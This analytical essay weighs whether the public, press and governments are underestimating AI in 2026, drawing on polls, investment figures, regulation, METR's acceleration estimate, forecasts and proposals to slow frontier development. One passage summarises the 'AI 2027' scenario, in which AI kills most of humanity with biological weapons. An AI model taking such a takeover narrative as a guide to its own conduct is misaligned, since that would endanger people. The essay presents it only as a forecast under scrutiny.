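|---|---|---|
| Buttigieg | Americans, especially politicians | They know about AI but have not prepared for it |
| Mounk | Leading newspapers and broadcasters | They cover AI but dismiss it |
| Shumer | Most people at most companies | They judge AI by old or free versions and do not use it seriously |
| Clark | Economists, bankers and policymakers | They follow AI but expect too little change |

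None of the four thinks people are unaware of AI. Cousins and Einstein similarly complained in 1945 and 1946 of inattention to a bomb that everyone knew about. Mounk and Clark mainly accuse people of underestimating AI. Polls about attention can't settle that disagreement, which is about how large the change will be and how soon it will come.

### The replies to Shumer

*Fortune* published a shortened version of the essay from Shumer's website on 11 February. By then the essay had gone viral on X, and John Coogan, a host of the technology talk show TBPN, was calling it "the current thing in tech and business". Its spread is evidence against its claim that people are ignoring AI, because people don't share long articles about a subject they are ignoring. This evidence is limited because Coogan was describing the technology industry and its followers, while Shumer was writing for his friends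 and relatives outside it.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objected that Covid infections followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off because there are only so many people to infect. He expects AI to affect ordinary life through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. This objection does little to weaken Shumer's comparison, because Covid closed schools and offices during the steep part of its curve. The prospect of infections levelling off later was no reason not to prepare in March 2020.

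Coogan is more persuasive about who needs to pay attention. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone. New coding tools mattered immediately to programmers, but Coogan struggled to think what his friends outside the industry should do about them that month. A surgeon's patients still wanted him to operate, and parents weren't ready to leave their children with a robot. For people like these, ignoring the latest models may have been reasonable, just as it was reasonable for factory owners whose steam engines still worked in 1895 to wait before replacing them. Coogan did agree with Shumer that many people outside the industry were judging AI by old mistakes, such as pictures of hands with six fingers.

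Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work on technology policy at the Abundance Institute, replied nine days later in *Fortune* with *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). They agreed that the technology was transformative but called Shumer's tone irresponsible. They argued that people already gave AI plenty of attention, that too much of it was fear, and that legislators were feeling pressure to restrict AI as a result. They wished Shumer had promoted tax credits for training workers and laws protecting people's right to use computing tools.

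On the fifth question, whether more attention would change the outcome, Chilson and Frazier think it would, but for the worse if frightened voters push through bad laws. The sterilisation campaigns of the 1970s show that attention can do harm, although restrictions on software are much easier to reverse than sterilisation.

They also accuse Shumer of contradicting himself by saying both that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and that anyone can build an app by describing it. That objection is weak because a person can use a model to build an app without having any say in what the next model can do.

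The biggest difference between the two Februaries, which neither reply mentions, is in what the public thought. In February 2020, most Americans trusted the government to handle an outbreak. In March 2026, 79% told Blue Rose Research they were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*). Blue Rose works for Democrats, and its question suggested the worry to respondents, but the result still points to far less trust than people had before Covid.

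### Why the polls disagree

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly before the congressional elections of November 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives monthly answers to its open-ended question. *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives results from a survey for the news company Puck, in which voters chose from a list of 16 issues. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll on the pace of AI development by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the other figures in this table.

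| Pollster and month, 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | The advance of computers or technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |
| Puck, July | AI is the biggest issue facing the country | 2% |
| Puck, July | AI is the biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote for Congress | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues in my vote | 35% |
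| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Guardrails on AI are important | 91% |

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from how many issues people could choose. People gave Gallup about 1.3 answers each in September, and Puck allowed two. In AP-NORC's October poll, 85% of people counted the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five issues.

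The number of issues people can name affects AI's share much more than the economy's. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, a little under three times the 31% who named any economic problem to Gallup in September. AI was named by 35%, about 35 times the 1% who named technology to Gallup. These results are consistent with many people ranking AI fourth or fifth, so that they name it when they can list several issues but rarely when they can list only one or two.

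A low score in a pick-one poll doesn't show that people are ignoring an issue. In July, Puck found that 2% of voters put AI first, while taxes, abortion and gun rights got 1% each. Counting second choices, AI and taxes each got 4% and abortion got 2%, yet few people would say that Americans are ignoring abortion. Cost of living got 45%, which left a smaller share for every other issue.

Gallup's 1% is also an imperfect measure of attention to AI. In a sample of 1,000 it would be ten people, and the category includes complaints about computers unrelated to AI. Some worries about AI may be counted under other headings, but unemployment also got only 1% in September, so counting all of those answers as AI would make little difference. Gallup asks people to name a problem, so someone who thinks AI is the most important development in the world and expects it to be wonderful has no reason to name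 it.

Neither series rose clearly during the year. In Gallup's polling, less than half a percent of respondents named technology in March, and 1% did in August and September. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) puts the share choosing AI first or second at 3%, compared with 4% in July. Changes that small could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the share naming the coronavirus more than tripled in a month in 2020.

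Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. An issue near the bottom has plenty of room to rise, so AI could still be a minor concern. But the increase suggests that the public was reacting at least somewhat.

### How firm the worry is

People's answers about AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In March 2026, 56% told Blue Rose they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned when asked about losing a job in the next year for any reason. Anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should also be concerned about losing one for any reason, so the first figure should not be larger. Mentioning AI apparently worried some people who would not otherwise have been concerned.

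In a Blue Rose survey that January, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic. When people were asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. The slight difference between the questions doesn't explain why more than twice as many people were optimistic in response to the second. Many Americans had probably not settled on an opinion.

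Some of the largest majorities also came on questions that asked people to give up nothing. Few voters seem likely to tell a pollster that guardrails are unimportant. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, which few would object to either. Quinnipiac asked a more demanding question, whether people supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 86% still did, though most of them would not expect the delay to hurt them personally.

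Opinion about data centres looks firmer, because people can see the buildings and expect to pay for the electricity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% who said the same of Iran during a war. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year.

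Opposition to data centres shows attention to AI, but not to the transition that Buttigieg, Shumer and Clark describe. Someone can campaign against a data centre because of its noise and water use without having a view on whether AI will replace lawyers. Hilgartner and Bosk would probably have expected this, since a building site gives newspapers and local councils something new to argue about every week, while a labour market forecast does not.

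### What came first instead

Voters were focused on issues other than AI. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance had just reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy was very important to the midterm vote of 84% of registered voters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's October list.

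People in other countries mostly named similar problems. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries and areas. In the median country, 23% of people named an economic issue, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. Technology was not among the four leading themes, though some people who named work may have been thinking of automation.

In an April survey of senior Capitol Hill staff, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the elections, while 93% expected inflation to be. The survey measured what staff thought voters cared about, not what staff themselves thought mattered, and they were broadly right about voters. But politicians tend to spend their time on what they and their staff think voters care about.

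Some campaign researchers saw an opportunity in the same figures. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist messages about AI won Democrats more support than messages on other topics. One of its example scripts said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years, without saying who had made the projection. If campaigns use scripts like that, AI will get more attention, but voters won't necessarily be better informed.

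### Money, use and law

Investors were giving AI enormous attention by 2026. Reuters reported in November, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That is about eight times the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project, which was roughly $36 billion in today's money.

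Investors were already paying attention to AI, and share prices had moved before Shumer's essay appeared. He wrote that fear of AI had cut the value of software companies by $1 trillion in a week that month. Investors had reacted much more slowly to Covid. They can still overestimate or underestimate AI, as they did the internet.

More than a billion people use AI, so it is not a technology that people have never come across. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may give no thought to AI's effect on society. According to Labow, only 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the 2026 elections, and 10% to decide how to vote. Shumer complained that people did not use AI seriously at work, and the number of users can't show whether he was right.

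Mainstream news coverage was extensive too. On the day Coogan replied to Shumer, his newsletter linked to AI stories from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. A technology newsletter picks out such stories, so this is not a fair sample of the news. But it also linked to a *New Yorker* article about what Anthropic's model Claude is, and the same magazine had earlier been the source of Mounk's worst example.

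Governments had also begun to act. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Whether or not the decision was wise, it shows that the government was paying attention to AI.

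On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A law like this takes years to pass, so European politicians had been paying attention well before Buttigieg and Shumer wrote. Governments may already have permanent staff working on an issue that few voters name, as Peters and Hogwood found for American agencies.

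Some of the people building AI still thought governments were doing too little. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is good evidence of concern inside the industry, but it doesn't show that the government was ignoring AI, since a government can study such a request closely and still turn it down.

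### Who is ignoring what

Nearly all Americans are aware of AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% thought it was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace, leaving about 3% without an opinion. Far fewer rank AI as the most important issue, and much the same was true of the atomic bomb in 1946.

Voters may be right to rank AI below prices and a war. A family that can't pay its bills this month has a good reason to put prices first, even if AI will matter more in ten years. Buttigieg does not say which issue voters should worry about less. Their ranking would be a serious mistake only if AI will affect people's lives as quickly as he and Shumer expect and voters could do something useful about it now.

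Companies' attention to AI is harder to judge. Those that build AI or lend money for it are plainly not neglecting it, but Shumer was talking about ordinary employers and their staff. He supported his claim with stories, such as one about a lawyer friend who kept finding reasons not to use AI. Those stories may be typical, but a survey of how people use AI at work would be much better evidence.

The claim of neglect is strongest for party politics. Labow reports that large majorities wanted the government to act, but 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. This distrust doesn't prove that the parties had ignored AI, since voters may have heard their plans and disliked them. But with so few congressional staff expecting AI to matter in the elections, candidates had little reason to explain what they would do about it.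 Buttigieg's complaint about politicians therefore holds up better than Shumer's about everyone else. It was more accurate in June 2025 than after the summer of 2026, by which time the American government had forced models off the market and the European Commission could fine their makers.

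## How the claim about AI fares on the other four questions

Mounk and Clark may be right that people underestimate AI, but that depends on what AI can do, how much of society it will change, and when. The evidence is very strong about what AI can do, mixed about the size of its effects, and poor about their timing.

### Proofs and programs that anyone can check

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Others have since verified the proof independently. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. By early September, OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The Dutch historian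 Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, adds that OpenAI has published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems.

Large programs are also easy to check, because people can run them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

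Anyone with the right training or software can check a mathematical proof that Claude helped to find, without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude helped. Pons and Fleischmann's evidence for cold fusion was harder to check, because it came from delicate measurements of heat that nobody could produce on demand. For this reason, AI is not another cold fusion, although some critics call it a con.

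A better argument from sceptics is that AI can pass a test and still fail at the job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

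This is a good reason to distrust a company's test scores, but a proof can't contain a hidden clue of that kind. AI therefore passes the first question about as clearly as fission did. The machines of 1964 were real too, but the predicted mass unemployment did not follow. Buttigieg and Shumer's predictions of changes to work and society need separate evidence.

### Fast progress in the laboratory, small effects outside

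The most striking evidence that AI's effects could be very large comes from inside Anthropic. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

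METR's main measure combines scores on many tests into a single index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results:

| What METR calculated | New pace, where the old pace is 1 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

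METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2.

Outsiders can't check this estimate the way they can check a proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other developers. However, METR took no payment for the work, and even its lowest figure is a slight acceleration.

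The effect on the American economy so far is much less impressive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the new data centres. He found that building them had raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. The gain was about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom that came with them.

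Furman's figure measures spending on AI, not the work AI does, so his estimate would be much the same if the data centres stood idle. He sees early signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. METR and Furman can both be right, because a company's models can improve twice as fast for a year before most other companies change how they work.

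Investors are betting on a large effect. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American AI investment will average about 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a bigger share than the country spent in its canal, railway, electrification or motorway booms. But investors have misjudged technology before, and much of this money is for projects that are not yet finished.

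Figures on jobs are harder to interpret. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend. The figure comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people companies never hired, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

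The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, models could do very little office work unaided, so something else, such as higher interest rates, probably explains the early part of the fall. AI could still explain more of the recent part. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve describe the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They also found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. They did most of this analysis by June 2026, so it can't show the effects of that autumn's models.

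### A wedding without AI

In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding and noticing how easy it would have been not to think about AI at all. He used it only for searching and creative work, such as his guests' seating chart. He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Earlier industrial revolutions, he writes, gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing, but AI's benefits may reach them indirectly, through a new medicine they never connect with AI. He expects the average American's daily life to look very similar in 50 years.

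*The “AI 2027” Scenario*, an essay in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, includes a related guess that many people would give up AI before their phones or the web. Researchers could test this by offering people money to go without each, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did for search engines and email.

Lambert is persuasive about the present, but four years is too short a time to judge. The first industrial revolution did little to raise most British workers' living standards for decades, as Lambert mentions. In 1886, four years after Edison began selling electric light in Manhattan, few Americans had it at home.

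He also thinks AI is becoming as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy. If he is right, cutting the cost of that work by 10% would produce a gain of 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%, over three times the gain from an invention that cuts costs by 30% in a twentieth of the economy. The way people earn a living could change a great deal even if daily life looked much the same.

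### Why AI could take decades to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call it a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people then have to change how they work to use them. Progress can be very fast at the start of this process and still slow at the end.

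They found about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check. They also compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through similar practice and correction, but took more than twenty years because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

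Widespread use can also be shallow. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. These figures are over two years old, and models have improved enormously since. But the same calculation would apply today, and it still requires knowing how much of people's work involves AI, as well as how many people use it.

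Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new diagnostic system. Writing and testing the software takes four years, and clinical trials, official approval and staff training take the other six. If AI does the software work ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years. Even if the software took no time, the hospital would still need six years.

In April 2025 the essay said that AI's effect on real-world software engineering seemed modest, but 15 months later Sumner described the rewriting of Bun. The essay's theory can partly explain this. Programmers can test code quickly and a failed test hurts nobody, so software should change earlier than hospitals. But anyone who relied on the essay to judge how soon programming would change would have been badly surprised.

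### AI that speeds up AI

Unlike electric motors, AI can help to design better versions of itself. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and it is the main reply to people who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

Williams cites another of METR's measures, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long skilled people need for it. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold in a year:

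2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3

Doubling every four months means growing 8-fold in a year, and doubling every three months means 16-fold.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mostly from using AI. Narayanan added an exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, where he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This exception is large because many of his opponents expect such a discontinuity. He still thinks that nothing companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

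Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI can shorten the slow part of the process. AI can write the code that connects a new product to a company's old systems, and it can answer employees' questions at any hour. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories could with electric motors. But AI can't make a patient's disease progress faster in a clinical trial, so industries will probably change at very different speeds.

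### Forecasts more than twenty years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI lab leaders expect big changes much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Digg reported a forecast by his co-founder Shane Legg in November, and Bregman quotes one by Jack Clark in an earlier essay, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*.

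| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047, on the same assumption |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | By about 2029 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Clark | AI builds more powerful AI by itself | 60% chance by 2028 |

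Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay it by years, while Legg's is a minimal standard. But people who expected AI to soon match the full range of human abilities would be unlikely to put the institute's milestone around 2050.

Neither group is an ideal guide. The leaders see unreleased models, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. The panel has less to gain, but it answered before the summer, when AI began to advance much faster, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Superforecasters also badly underestimated AI progress on one question in a 2022 tournament. Williams notes that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that July.

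Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are more about how people think history works than about the technology. They call those who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two groups disagree about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress keeps accelerating.

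Their oldest example is Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling. He turned this into a general law of acceleration and predicted that by 2025 or earlier progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". A century later the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology levels off but a steeper one replaces it, so overall progress never slows. Coogan drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar series of curves.

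Fisher and Severini are convincing about the distant dates but less so about the near future. No test of today's models can show whether AI will match every profession in 2030 or 2050, so people rely on comparisons with electricity or on the growth of computing power. But METR could at least try to measure whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, since that involves one company over a few months.

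### Kokotajlo, Zitron and Bregman

Bregman instead asks who has been right before. He imagines one group of experts who sound reasonable but keep making wrong predictions, and another who sound mad but keep being right. He used to believe the AI sceptics but changed his mind when he compared the two groups' records.

His example of someone who sounded mad is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, and that AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) calls Kokotajlo's predictions "frighteningly accurate".

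*Introducing AI 2027* lists some of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not come, which was a prediction about society and not about what AI could do.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, "AI 2027", came out in April 2025. In it, researchers at the leading laboratory wake up in mid-2027 to find that AI has done a week's work overnight, and in 2030 AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman writes that the world is running five months ahead of this schedule. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own organisation. It can only cover the scenario's opening stages, because nobody can yet score the predictions for 2027 and later, including the deaths in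 2030.

Bregman's sceptic is Ed Zitron, a writer who has repeatedly predicted that AI would stop improving and its finances would collapse. Luu checked 26 of his predictions, and Bregman reports that all but one were wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's boss deserved to lose his job for setting a target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million.

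Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, then read the original posts. He left out predictions that nobody could prove wrong and those that were almost bound to come true. For example, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Leaving these out seems right, but it affects the score. Zitron got one prediction out of 26 right, or 4%. If Luu had counted ten more predictions as safe as the OpenAI one, Zitron would have had 11 out of 36, or 31%.

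Choosing whom to score matters even more. Luu picked Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen, and suggests that confident, extreme opinions attract the biggest audiences. Kokotajlo became well known as a forecaster largely because his 2021 scenario came true. If 200 people had written similar scenarios and each had a 2% chance of doing as well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. With only ten people, it would be about 18%. Few people were writing such detailed forecasts in 2021, so Kokotajlo probably deserves much of the credit.

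Bregman would have reached a different answer by comparing a different pair of people. Kurzweil, for example, expected very fast progress and did badly in Luu's count of futurists. Williams describes a group of "responsible" sceptics, including Narayanan, who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that it will soon transform everything, and scoring Zitron doesn't test their view. Most of the forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* were also too optimistic, so Bregman can't fairly say that the enthusiasts as a group have simply been right.

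Still, the records are a good reason to stop listening to people who say that AI is about to stop improving. They are much weaker evidence about how AI will affect society. Forecasters can extend a graph of computing power or test scores because progress on these depends mostly on what a few companies do with chips and algorithms, while the effect on jobs or elections depends on how millions of people respond. The science-fiction writers whom Arb scored also predicted machines better than their social effects, and even Bregman, when he grants the sceptics a point, describes the enthusiasts' successes as successes in predicting capabilities.

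The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, argues that people should ignore most of these forecasts. She calls the record of predictions about disruptive technology abysmal, and advises asking who gains if the public believes one. That advice is sensible when the forecast comes from a company about to sell shares. But a poor record of prediction also counts against confident forecasts that AI will change little, and it is no reason to doubt a proof that people can check.

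### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Decisions like this are one way attention to AI's risks could change the outcome.

The delay itself seems to achieve very little. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled it. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay affects only *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can presumably make up most of the lost time.

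Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how far each wait would postpone *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
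|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 37 days, for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | 126 days, for superintelligence |

The waiting periods cause more delay because they apply to every new model, although researchers can keep using the previous one. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". A linear extrapolation from the two results for waiting periods puts the wait needed for a one-year delay at about 180 days, though the real relationship may not be linear.

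All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model also assumes that AI research will soon be automated. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and low estimates help its case. But the basic reasoning is sound, since pausing one step of a process does little to slow it if the other steps continue.

The length of the delay also doesn't measure all of its benefit. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making models behave as intended. If its staff fix a serious weakness in that time, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the next model is only three days late, whereas a longer delay without such a fix would not have helped much.

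Larger effects would require governments. *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 AI company employees, points out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

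Bregman opposes a moratorium because companies that can't build data centres in California will build them in Texas or Abu Dhabi. But in the same essay he says democratic countries control vital parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, including the Dutch company that makes the necessary machines. If so, they could limit new data centres almost anywhere. It is unclear whether they could agree to do this, but attention from voters might help.

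### Whether to wait for a disaster

Governments often regulate a technology only after something goes wrong, and this can work well. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, including automatic halts to trading. The market had recovered most of its losses within minutes, so waiting for the accident did fairly little harm.

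Waiting for a disaster to prompt action would be a bad plan for a harm that spreads faster than people can respond, as Covid-19 did. People also have to draw the right lesson from the disaster. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. After a serious cyberattack, companies might respond by buying more AI to defend themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, the models could improve a great deal while a government was holding its inquiry.

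Acting early also has drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They worry that such measures would concentrate power, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure. A long halt to AI research would also delay new medicines for people who are ill now.

Some measures make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports this, although he thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. A government could introduce such evaluators without halting any research, and could withdraw them if they proved useless. They would also let the government learn whether AI research is speeding up without relying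 on what companies choose to publish.
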